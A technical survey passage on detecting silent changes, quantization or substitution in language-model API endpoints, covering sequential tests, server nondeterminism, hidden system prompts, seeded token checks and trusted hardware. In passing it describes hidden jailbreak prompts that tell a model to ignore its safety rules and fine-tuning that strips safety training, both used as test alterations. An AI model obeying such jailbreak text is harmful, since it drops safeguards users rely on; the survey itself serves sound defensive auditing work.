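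Stability Monitor compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline, initially the first fingerprint. It adds up the energy distances for all prompts and computes a p-value by shuffling the answers within each prompt. It then uses e-value methods to accumulate evidence from the p-values over time. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

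Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a model they ran themselves, with one fingerprint an hour:

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 0.6B | 1 |
| Inference software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | Qwen2.5 14B from 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Each change caused exactly one alarm. The test detected an 8-bit copy immediately, which is impressive given how often the MMD test missed 8-bit copies of small models, although this model was larger and the fingerprint used more answers. The temperature result shows the benefit of accumulating evidence, since the first 17 fingerprints were not enough to trigger an alarm. That detection took 14,400 requests in all.

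The experiments provide little evidence about false alarms because the system collected only a few fingerprints before each change. The paper doesn't give the threshold or the formula for accumulating evidence, so a reader can't calculate the ARL.

In November 2025, Stability Monitor recorded no changes on the Kimi K2 endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint triggered an alarm. The confirmed cause of a December alarm on Parasail's endpoint for the same model was that the company had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

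### Can p-values that share a baseline be multiplied?

Multiplying e-values is the fastest way to accumulate evidence, but each e-value must be a fair bet given the earlier results. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) states the condition for p-values, which is that the next p-value must fall below $x$ with probability at most $x$, whatever the earlier results were.

P-values that share a baseline don't meet this condition. If the baseline is unusual by chance, every later sample will look different from it, so one low p-value makes the next more likely to be low.

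Suppose the true frequency of "heads" is 50% and never changes, but the baseline contains 60 heads in 100 answers. About 6% of baselines are at least this far from 50%. Each day the tester collects 100 new answers and compares them with the baseline using a two-proportion z-test. The test rejects at the 5% level about 24% of the time. If the tester converts each day's p-value $p$ to $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ and multiplies the results, the product typically grows by about 40% a day and reaches 1,000 after about 20 days. With samples of this size, roughly one baseline in seven is unusual enough to make the product grow without limit on an unchanged endpoint.

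If Stability Monitor multiplies its e-values, it has this problem too. Its choice of new baselines could make it worse, because the fingerprint that triggers a false alarm is likely to be unusual, and the system then compares all later fingerprints with it. This could contribute to a run of alarms like DeepInfra's, though real variation between servers is at least as plausible an explanation. A tester can reduce the risk by collecting a fresh baseline after each alarm.

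*E-values* (2019) shows that the average of several e-values for the same hypothesis is also an e-value, even when they are dependent because they share a baseline. A tester who plans 20 checks can add up the e-values as they come in, divide by 20, and reject if the result ever reaches 20. However, averaging makes detection slower. If a change comes halfway through, the ten remaining e-values must average almost 40, which requires p-values of around 1 in 6,400 and at least that many reshuffles.

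A larger baseline also helps. With 5,000 baseline answers and 100 new ones a day, even a baseline two standard errors off would let the product shrink on most days, as it should. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a different monitor that reuses one baseline, which they call a calibration set. Their guarantee on the ARL holds in the limit as the calibration set grows. In their experiments, 30 calibration observations were enough, but the monitor compared one new observation at a time, so chance errors in the baseline mattered less than they would with large new samples.

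A tester who has a trusted copy of the model can avoid reusing a baseline. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send each new prompt to both the original model and the current one. Because both answers are new, the bets can be fair, and the tester can multiply them. The trusted copy is necessary because nobody can collect new answers from last month's endpoint.

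### Learning what to bet on

In the method of Richter and colleagues, the monitor also learns from the data how to bet. A separate program scores each answer from 0 to 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on all the earlier scores, then places the bet. If the original model's answer scores $b$ and the current model's scores $b'$, the tester's money changes by the factor

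$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

If the two models behave identically, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average, so the numerator averages 1. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes every bet slightly unfavorable, so small differences don't build up into an alarm. With $\varepsilon = 0$, any difference in the scores counts as a change.

To test the method, the team fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 8B versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. On unchanged models, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. The test is sequential and has a fixed starting date, so it suits a regulator checking whether a model still behaves as it did when certified. Continuous monitoring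 would require restarting the bets, as an e-detector does.

Zhou and colleagues built an e-detector that learns in a similar way but needs only one stream of data. Before each observation $X_t$, the monitor uses the earlier ones to choose a function $\hat f_t$ that it expects to be higher after a change. It then bets on the gap between the function's value on the new observation and $\bar f_t$, the function's average over the calibration set:

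$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\,\big(1 + \lambda\,[\hat f_t(X_t) - \bar f_t]\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mention the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. If this change were known in advance, $\hat f_t$ could be 1 for reviews that mention the atmosphere and 0 for the rest. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the money would grow by 24% after each review with a mention and shrink by 26% after each review without one. After the change, one dollar would become 1,000 dollars in about 45 reviews. In practice, the monitor has to find the difference first, without using the calibration set, because otherwise the bets would not be fair.

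Some monitors learned from embeddings, while others asked a language model to suggest yes-or-no questions. On the restaurant reviews, the monitors that used suggested questions reacted fastest, and their questions soon included whether a review mentions the atmosphere. The team also monitored clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system writes drafts that doctors edit. After a known model update, the monitors that used embeddings, alone or combined with suggested questions, reacted fastest. The questions helped explain the change by showing that doctors less often needed to restructure the notes or delete unnecessary content.

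Monitoring real use in this way requires no extra queries to the model, but a shift can come from the users as well as the model. In the clinical data, doctors might have started editing less carefully. Xie (2026) also notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the observations depend on each other, because users react to earlier answers and software feeds one answer into the next prompt. Any guarantee that assumes independence, including the one for the calibration-set monitor, may then fail. Xie proposes reducing each interaction to a score, such as whether the model refused, and using change-point methods that allow for dependence. Fixed probes avoid much of this problem because the tester sends the same prompts regardless of the model's earlier answers.

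### Slow drift

Whether a monitor notices a gradual change, such as a slow move of traffic to a new version, depends largely on its baseline.

Suppose the frequency of a token rises from 50% to 80% over 30 days, by one percentage point a day, and the tester collects 100 answers daily. With a moving baseline that compares each day with the day before, the average gap is one point and its standard error is about seven, so the test's power on any given day is hardly above the false-positive rate. With a baseline fixed on the first day, the gap accumulates, and the test reaches 80% power by day 19. A moving baseline that lags by a week gives more power than one that lags by a day, but the gap is still only seven points.

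A fixed baseline has its own weaknesses. Any chance error in it affects every later comparison, and the test keeps raising alarms after a lasting change that the tester accepts, such as new hardware. Xie, citing work on control charts for groups of AI agents, warns that a fixed baseline may not suit systems meant to keep learning. The test by Richter and colleagues partly addresses these weaknesses with a tolerance, which lets an endpoint drift a set amount from the baseline before evidence of a change builds up.

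Stability Monitor keeps its baseline until it raises an alarm, then replaces it. Slow drift will eventually trigger an alarm, but a long drift can appear in the log as several small changes, none of which shows how far the endpoint has moved in total. A tester who saved the original fingerprint can compare it with the latest one to measure the total change, without new queries.

A baseline can also come from other endpoints. Leshin and colleagues compare each provider's daily answers with the pooled answers of all the other providers of the same model, then divide the distance by the median distance across providers. A provider with a ratio of 2 differs from the rest twice as much as the median provider does. Since all the answers are equally recent, this baseline doesn't go out of date or absorb a single provider's drift. However, it can't reveal a change that all the providers make together.

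## Why an unchanged model can fail the test

The false-alarm rates so far assume that an endpoint with the same weights keeps giving answers from the same distribution. But the answers also depend on how busy the server is, on text the provider adds to the prompt, and on settings the tester may not control. Any of these can make a test reject an endpoint that serves the weights the provider claims.

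### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes the logits of two tokens, each as a sum of four terms:

| Token | Terms | Added one at a time | Added in two pairs | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.3, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.42 |
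| B | 12.4, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 12.28 |

Rounding removes each small term when the terms are added one at a time, but when they are added in pairs, two of them combine into 0.08, which is just enough to change the last digit. At temperature zero, the model would pick B in the first case and A in the second. A real logit is a sum of thousands of products, and the same kind of rounding happens in every earlier layer.

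In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order of addition varies mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each processor core has enough work to compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts. The tester's logits therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Engineers often blamed parallel processors that finish at unpredictable times, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time.

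Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3 235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, explain why most tokens are stable and a few are not. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other randomly chosen prompts. The logits varied about equally for all tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax formula. At temperature 1, a small change in a token's logit $z$ changes its probability $p$ at the rate

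$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

Raising a logit by 0.125 moves a probability of 50% to 53.1%, but one of 99% only to 99.1%. The variation was similar across four models and four kinds of chip, and it grew with batch size. The experiments used one chip at a time and batches of at most 16, so a large commercial service may vary more.

The most useful probes are also the most sensitive to this noise. A border input, with its two tied tokens, magnifies a shift in the logits whether it comes from an update or a busy server. Because server load rises and falls while an update lasts, the B3IT study's rule that a shift must persist for four days filters out much of the noise.

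### What batch-invariant kernels fix

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. He wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms in the same order whatever the batch size, for the three operations that involve long sums. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels also slowed the server. In a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the serving program SGLang has since gained a deterministic mode based on this work.

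Batch-invariant kernels remove only the effect of batch size. A different chip or software version may still add numbers in a different order, so a provider with mixed hardware could use these kernels on every machine and still return varying answers.

A tester who runs a trusted copy can use the kernels too, but this may make the comparison worse, because the reference sample would then lack the load noise in the endpoint's answers. On a border input, the reference might always give the same token while the endpoint alternates between two, even though both serve the same weights.

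### How often identical requests agree

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured the noise on commercial endpoints while trying to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They preregistered the study, fixing its design and pass marks in advance, including how consistent the judge had to be, and the judge never passed. In one test, they sent 100 requests, each asking the model to rank ten candidate solutions, and sent exactly the same requests again at least 24 hours later. They required 99 of the 100 rankings to match, but only 78 did.

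Most of the differences were small. In 11 of the 22 changed rankings, only two neighboring candidates swapped places, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. A ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairs, so the ranking often changes even when each pair has only a small chance of flipping. Requiring long outputs to match exactly magnifies noise in the same way.

An overnight change to the model could have explained the result, so Zhu and Zhang repeated the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Two runs on the same day typically agreed on 80.5% of the rankings, and two runs on different days on 80.0%. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%, although agreement between runs fell to 78% on one day. Waiting overnight therefore made almost no difference. Same-day runs also disagreed on four providers, each serving a different model, with typical agreement ranging from 74% to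 88%.

Some APIs return a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the server's configuration, but it did not help predict whether answers would agree. OpenAI's endpoint returned 19 different codes during one day's requests, and answers with the same code agreed slightly less often than answers with different codes. DeepSeek's code never changed, yet its rankings agreed only 88% of the time.

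Zhu and Zhang then ran an open-weight model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels. Repeated rankings disagreed 1.28% of the time when the server was otherwise idle and 10.75% of the time when it was also handling eight streams of other requests. This is surprising, because load should not affect the results with such kernels.

The two figures leave out malformed rankings. Counting them as disagreements makes the increase 2.4-fold, from 7.2% to 17%. The experiment covered only one model, one software setup and one pattern of load. It shows that testers can't assume a server is deterministic just because its deterministic mode is on. It doesn't establish that load causes the noise on commercial endpoints, and Zhu and Zhang don't claim that it does.

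### Hidden system prompts

Server noise is usually small, but text that the provider adds to the tester's prompt can have a much larger effect, because the same weights then compute every token from a different input. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models and found that 44% had token counts that did not fit the model's official chat template. Only nine had a constant surplus of tokens, and for five of those the surplus was one token, which is more likely a formatting difference than a system prompt.

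To see how tests respond to added text, Wang and colleagues took five small open-weight models and changed nothing but the system message. They compared each version with the same model without a system message. Besides the Hamming MMD test, they ran a rank-based test, which scores answers by their probability under the reference model, and their own tool-choice test. The table gives the number of models rejected:

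| System message | MMD | Rank-based | Tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 67% | 53% | 7% |

These rates are rough because they come from only fifteen comparisons. Even if the comparisons are independent, the 95% intervals are about 38% to 88% for MMD and 0% to 32% for tool choice. But when Wang and colleagues compared each of 36 models with itself without a system message, the MMD test rejected none, so the added text clearly affects the test's result.

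A system prompt lowers the accuracy of Parikh's one-word classifier by 6 to 16 points, but collecting more answers recovers most of that loss. With 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy was 100% without a system prompt and 94% or 91% with one.

### Comparing choices of tools

The tool-choice test is a one-hot MMD test on which of several equivalent tools the model calls. It is less sensitive to added text because it ignores wording. A typical probe asks the model to schedule a team meeting with tools such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". The tester lists the tools in a new order each time. For each tool, the test takes the difference between the reference's and the endpoint's share of calls, and the test statistic is proportional to the sum of the squares of these differences.

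Suppose the reference picks three tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With an added system prompt, the same model might pick them 56%, 34% and 10% of the time, which contributes 0.0032 to the sum. A different model that picks them 10%, 80% and 10% of the time contributes 0.5.

The test counts a missing or malformed tool call as a separate outcome. As a result, it wrongly rejected Gemma 3 1B, the only model it rejected, when the model's tool calls changed format under the customer-service prompt.

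Prompts that concern tools directly are more likely to make the test reject an unchanged model. In a further experiment on six models, adding a safety policy to the system prompt caused no rejections, while adding an agent framework's instructions for formatting tool calls caused two. Under each prompt, the MMD test rejected four of the six models and the rank-based test rejected all six.

The tool-choice test raises fewer false alarms, but it can miss a changed model. It accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B that both other tests rejected, though it rejected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. It also requires a trusted reference and a model that can use tools.

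Wang and colleagues also ran the tests on nine live OpenRouter endpoints. The tool-choice test accepted seven and the MMD test accepted one. The MMD test rejected all five endpoints with surplus tokens, which fits the idea that hidden text causes false rejections, but it also rejected three of the four without them. Providers do not disclose what they serve, so nobody knows which verdicts were right.

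### Settings, reasoning and routing

A tester can also cause a false rejection by comparing samples collected under different settings, sometimes unknowingly. Zhu and Zhang checked how APIs handle request settings and found the documentation wrong in four cases. One API exceeded its documented limit on output length 39-fold because the model reasoned by default. Another provider refused a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6.

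Even a small mismatch in settings can make an unchanged model fail the test. In the coin-toss example, the model answers "heads" 80% of the time at temperature 1 and 91% of the time at 0.6. If the reference sample used one temperature and the new sample the other, a test with about 160 answers per sample would reject 80% of the time. Temperatures of zero and just above zero are not interchangeable either, as the search for border inputs showed. The tester should check that each setting has an effect and then use identical values in both samples.

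Reasoning causes larger differences. In Parikh's audit, 11 of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash used reasoning on at least 99% of calls, three never did, and one did on 38%. A reference sample from one of those 11 would differ from the other four endpoints' answers even if they all served the same weights. For B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues try a plain request first, then one with reasoning turned off, then requests with growing reasoning budgets, and use the first kind that returns any text. Fixing the setting for each endpoint keeps later checks comparable, as long as the provider honors it.

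A gateway that chooses the provider for each request can contaminate the reference sample. On the day of Parikh's audit, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick without a fixed provider went to the endpoint that was serving Gemma 4. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the reference sample comes from a substitute model, and let $D$ be the MMD between the true model and the substitute. By the mixture formula, an endpoint serving the true model is then at a distance of $c^2 D$ from the reference, and one serving the substitute is at $(1-c)^2 D$. With $c = 0.4$, these distances are $0.16D$ and $0.36D$, compared with $0$ and $D$ for a clean reference. The test can therefore flag an endpoint that serves the true model, and it has more difficulty detecting the substitute.

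Parikh's comparisons between providers show the first effect. Both endpoints that really served Maverick differed significantly from the pooled answers of the other providers, but about half of each pool came from the Gemma 4 endpoint. Sending every reference request to the same provider avoids the problem, as does comparing providers one pair at a time.

### Calibrating on pairs that have not changed

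Server noise does not spoil a permutation test if it affects each answer independently. However, answers collected in the same hour share the same load and perhaps the same machine, so they tend to deviate together. Suppose an endpoint says "heads" half the time on average, but the rate drifts from hour to hour with a standard deviation of three percentage points. A tester compares two samples with an ordinary test at the 5% level. The actual false-alarm rates would be:

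| Answers per sample | Each sample from a single hour | Each sample spread over 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15% | 5% |
| 1,560 | 45% | 8% |

Collecting more answers in the same hour makes an unchanged model more likely to fail, because the test becomes precise enough to detect differences between one hour and another. Spreading the requests over many hours averages out these differences. If the reference model is available now, the tester can alternate requests between it and the endpoint, so that both samples cover the same period. If the reference is last month's behavior, the new sample should at least cover the same hours of the day and days of the week.

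The shuffling can also account for when the answers were collected. Zhu and Zhang checked their comparison of two days by reassigning whole runs instead of single answers. Ten runs divide into two groups of five in 252 ways, and 98% of these divisions gave a gap at least as large as the observed one, so the test found no noticeable difference between the days. Shuffling whole runs requires at least four runs per sample to reach the 5% level.

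The most direct way to calibrate the test is to run it on pairs of samples from an unchanged model, with the same prompts, sample sizes and timing as in the real test. If the tester has $m$ such results and raises an alarm only when a new result exceeds all of them, the false-alarm probability is $1/(m+1)$, which is 5% for 19 pairs and 1% for 99. The pairs should not share samples, so Zhu and Zhang's ten runs provide only five pairs, although 45 pairings are possible. An hourly monitor with one false alarm a year would need about 8,760 pairs under this rule, so it is more practical to estimate the typical spread of the results and accumulate evidence with a method such as CUSUM.

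Zhu and Zhang recommend running a small pilot before setting a pass mark, then using a simulation to check that a sound system would pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%. Their own pass mark of 99% was unattainable from the start, as a pilot costing three yuan (less than a dollar) eventually showed. In another simulation, combining five repeated rankings into one raised exact agreement from 80% to 98%.

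Testers cannot easily confirm that a calibration pair is unchanged. A trusted copy on the tester's own server will not change, but it may be much less noisy than a busy provider's endpoint. The endpoint's own history has the right level of noise, but it may include a silent update, which would widen the apparent spread and make later changes harder to detect. The live rule in the logprob study by Chauvin and colleagues has this weakness because it sets each endpoint's threshold from that endpoint's recent history. The rule also makes the monitor least sensitive on the noisiest endpoints.

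Repeated sampling does not reveal the effect of a hidden system prompt that never changes. This does not matter when the tester compares an endpoint with its own past outputs, because the prompt affects both samples. To compare the endpoint with a trusted copy, the tester has to run the copy under several plausible prompts, templates and precisions, and reject the endpoint only if it differs from all of them. Gao and colleagues did this with two precisions. Each configuration the tester allows makes some real substitutions harder to detect.

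### Are these false alarms?

A rejection is a false alarm by any reasonable definition if it happens only because one sample was collected when traffic was light and the other when it was heavy. A rejection caused by a hidden system prompt is correct under Gao and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns outputs, because the outputs really differ. Wang and colleagues count the same rejection as an error because they ask whether the endpoint serves the claimed weights.

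Users have reason to care about both questions. The Grok incidents in 2025 involved modified system prompts, and a test designed to ignore such prompts might have missed them. Providers may also count fewer things as changes than their customers do. Anthropic's documentation, cited by Zhu and Zhang, states that the weights behind a model name stay fixed but that changes to the servers can cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic difference as a change and argue that providers should disclose it. But it would be unfair to accuse a company of selling a fake model because it added a line to the prompt.

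It can help to run both a sensitive test, which shows whether the outputs differ, and a more tolerant one, based on tool choices or a fingerprint, which shows whether the model still resembles the one claimed. An endpoint that fails the first and passes the second probably serves the claimed model in an unexpected way. The cause could be an added prompt or a different reasoning setting, but it could also be 4-bit weights, as with the copy of Qwen2.5 7B.

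## Testing a provider that may be hiding a substitution

A provider that secretly serves a cheaper model wants to pass the test, whereas one that adds a system prompt or changes a reasoning setting usually does so for innocent reasons and has no particular interest in the result. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model servers, assumes that a cheating provider is rational and wants to cut its computing costs or inflate its customers' bills. Under that assumption, the provider would not spend more on fooling the tester than the substitution saves.

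### Fresh and fixed probes

A provider that recognizes a probe can treat it differently from ordinary traffic. A pass on a fixed, public set of probes is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on fresh prompts that look like normal requests.

Suppose one provider in ten substitutes a cheaper model, and a test on fresh prompts catches 90% of these providers at a 5% false-positive rate. A pass then lowers the probability of substitution from 10% to 1.2%. Now suppose the probes are public, and there is an even chance that a dishonest provider recognizes them and passes as often as an honest one. A pass then lowers the probability only to 5.8%. A failure raises it to 51%, compared with 67% on fresh prompts, because fewer dishonest providers fail. Fixed probes remain useful for finding accidental changes, which make up most of the documented cases.

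Fresh probes take more work because each needs its own reference answers. *KBF* automates this work for resold models, including closed ones. It generates harmless questions through the developer's own API and keeps those that the genuine model answers consistently, preferring questions that a cheaper model answers differently. On 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 money-saving substitutions and rejected none of the 16 genuine controls. With so few controls, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 17%.

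### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test (ICLR 2026) sends each prompt to the API only once, whereas the MMD test has to repeat its prompts. A tester can therefore use ordinary prompts, such as questions from everyday work.

1. Send a prompt to the API and save the answer.
2. Generate 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, using the same settings.
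3. Use the local copy to score all 101 answers.
4. Find the position of the API's answer among the 100 local ones.

The score depends on how predictable the answer is. At each step, the local copy ranks every token in its vocabulary by probability, and its top token has rank 1. If the tokens of an answer have ranks $k_1, \dots, k_L$, the score is the average logarithm of the rank:

$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln k_t$$

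An answer whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 has an average log rank of 0.36, and one made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0. Zhu and colleagues also tried four other scores, including the log-likelihood, but the average log rank best separated altered models from the originals.

Let $m$ be the number of local answers. The position of the API's answer is

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\big(\text{number of lower local scores} + U \times \text{number of equal local scores}\big)$$

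where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's answer beats 37 of the 100 local answers, ties with 4 and draws $U = 0.5$, its position is $(37 + 0.5 \times 4)/100 = 0.39$.

If the API serves the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, equally likely to take any position among the local answers. This holds for every prompt, so the tester can pool the positions from 100 unrelated prompts and check whether they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that picks unlikely tokens too often pushes the positions toward 1, and a lower temperature pushes them toward 0.

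The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the positions are. The tester sorts the $n$ positions from lowest to highest and compares the $i$-th, $r_{(i)}$, with $e_i = (i - 0.5)/n$, the value it would have if the spacing were perfectly even. The statistic adds up the squared gaps and a small constant:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_{(i)} - e_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

With four prompts, perfectly even positions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Positions of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. The threshold at the 5% level is about 0.46 for large samples and slightly lower for small ones, so the test rejects only for the second set.

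### What the rank test detects

In most experiments, Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and limited answers to 30 tokens. The MMD test had the same API budget, with ten answers to each of ten prompts. As in the team's MMD results given earlier, each score is the test's power averaged over shares of altered answers from 0 to 100%, so 0.05 is chance level. Even an excellent test scores below 1 because it misses the smallest shares.

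| Altered model | Chat, rank test | Chat, MMD | Code, rank test | Code, MMD | Math, rank test | Math, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
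| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

No method reliably detected the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. Apart from those, the rank test beat MMD in nine of twelve comparisons, sometimes narrowly.

Hidden jailbreaking prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, were much easier to detect. Across three such prompts and two models, the rank test scored 0.86 to 0.90 and MMD scored 0.75 to 0.82. The rank test also did best when the team replaced one model with another, across all pairings of five models.

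The team fine-tuned two models with LoRA on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data, or about 16 training steps. The learning rate was typical for LoRA, so this result supports the suspicion that real LoRA updates are easier to detect than those in TinyChange.

On live services, the rank test rejected Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It rejected Gemma-2 9B in 31% of trials at Nebius and Mistral 7B in 19% at Hugging Face. Zhu and colleagues count only rates above 50% as significant deviations. However, the test rejected the same Gemma model in only 6% of trials when it ran on a different local chip, so Nebius's version probably differed slightly from the reference too. None of these rejections proves a substitution, since a harmless system prompt can also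 make the test reject.

The test requires open weights and the hardware to run them, because checking 100 API answers means generating 10,000 answers locally. One workstation graphics card was enough for the small models tested, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need a server. Outsiders can't use the test on Claude or GPT because they don't have the weights. Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider that knows the method.

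*API-TAIL* also needs a local copy, but it adds a safeguard that matters if a rejection may lead to an accusation. It required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on every honest endpoint in the evaluation, not just on average, and this had to hold in at least 16 of 20 repetitions with new calibration samples.

### Comparing tokens under a shared random seed

A cooperative provider can make testing much easier. One way that requires little extra work is to let the tester choose the random seed, the number that determines all the pseudorandom draws. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use the seed in a method called Token-DiFR.

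Many servers sample a token by adding random noise $g_i$ to each logit $\ell_i$ and choosing the token with the highest total:

$$\hat t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

$T$ is the temperature. A tester who has the weights, the seed and the sampling code can recompute the noise and predict the token. If the endpoint returns a different token $t^*$, its score is the gap between the two totals:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

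In the coin-toss example, the logits are 1.39 for "heads" and 0 for "tails". Suppose that at temperature 1 the seed produces noise of 0.2 for "heads" and 1.0 for "tails". The totals are 1.59 and 1.00, so an honest server returns "heads". An answer of "tails" would score 0.59. Without the seed, "tails" would be unremarkable, because the model gives that answer 20% of the time.

Server noise can flip a token when the two totals are nearly equal, so the tester averages the scores over many tokens. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest servers. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with a ROC AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Detecting lower precision in the cache, which stores intermediate results for reuse, required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The hardest case was a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Qwen3 30B. When the honest samples came from several types of chip, the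 AUC was only 0.77 with 10,000 tokens. Matching the provider's hardware solved this problem.

The seed is especially useful against a dishonest provider because it leaves the provider almost no choice of tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues simulated an attempt to hide a quantized model, a detector based on average likelihood performed close to chance, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still worked.

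The method requires no extra computation from the provider, which only has to accept a seed and disclose its sampling procedure. The tester runs each answer through the local copy once, instead of generating 100 answers as in the rank test. Code is available for vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. The team has not evaluated the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

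At temperature zero, the noise term disappears and the tester needs no seed. In November 2025, the team used this setting to compare five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 output tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. The results apply only to requests at temperature zero.

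### Compact proofs from a model's activations

A provider can also return evidence from inside the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Once every 32 tokens, the server encodes the 128 largest activations in the last layer as the coefficients of a polynomial. The method uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. The tester, who needs the weights, runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values.

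Among other checks, the tester counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. The check fails if there are more than 38 mismatches. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28, while altered prompts caused at least 67. The method also identified every change of model in the experiments.

The proofs take 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Producing them adds about 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking one takes 81 milliseconds. Working code is public, but the proofs help customers only if a provider returns them. Ong and colleagues warn that 8-bit floating-point inference and slight fine-tuning are hard to distinguish from noise from an honest provider. Activation-DiFR, a related method from Karvonen and colleagues, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens by comparing compressed activations directly.

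Both methods prove that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. Token-DiFR also checks whether the model generated it, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Token-DiFR with Activation-DiFR. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models can't use any of these checks because they don't have the weights.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. At launch, the hardware signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, and a customer can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. This process, called attestation, can also work for closed models, because a customer can check a hash (a short code computed from the weights) without seeing the weights.

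Attestation proves that approved software is running on genuine hardware. It identifies the model only if the measurement covers the weights and the customer knows what value to expect. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a way to verify the hashes of the weights. Approved software can still contain mistakes, such as the compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and attestation does not rule these out.

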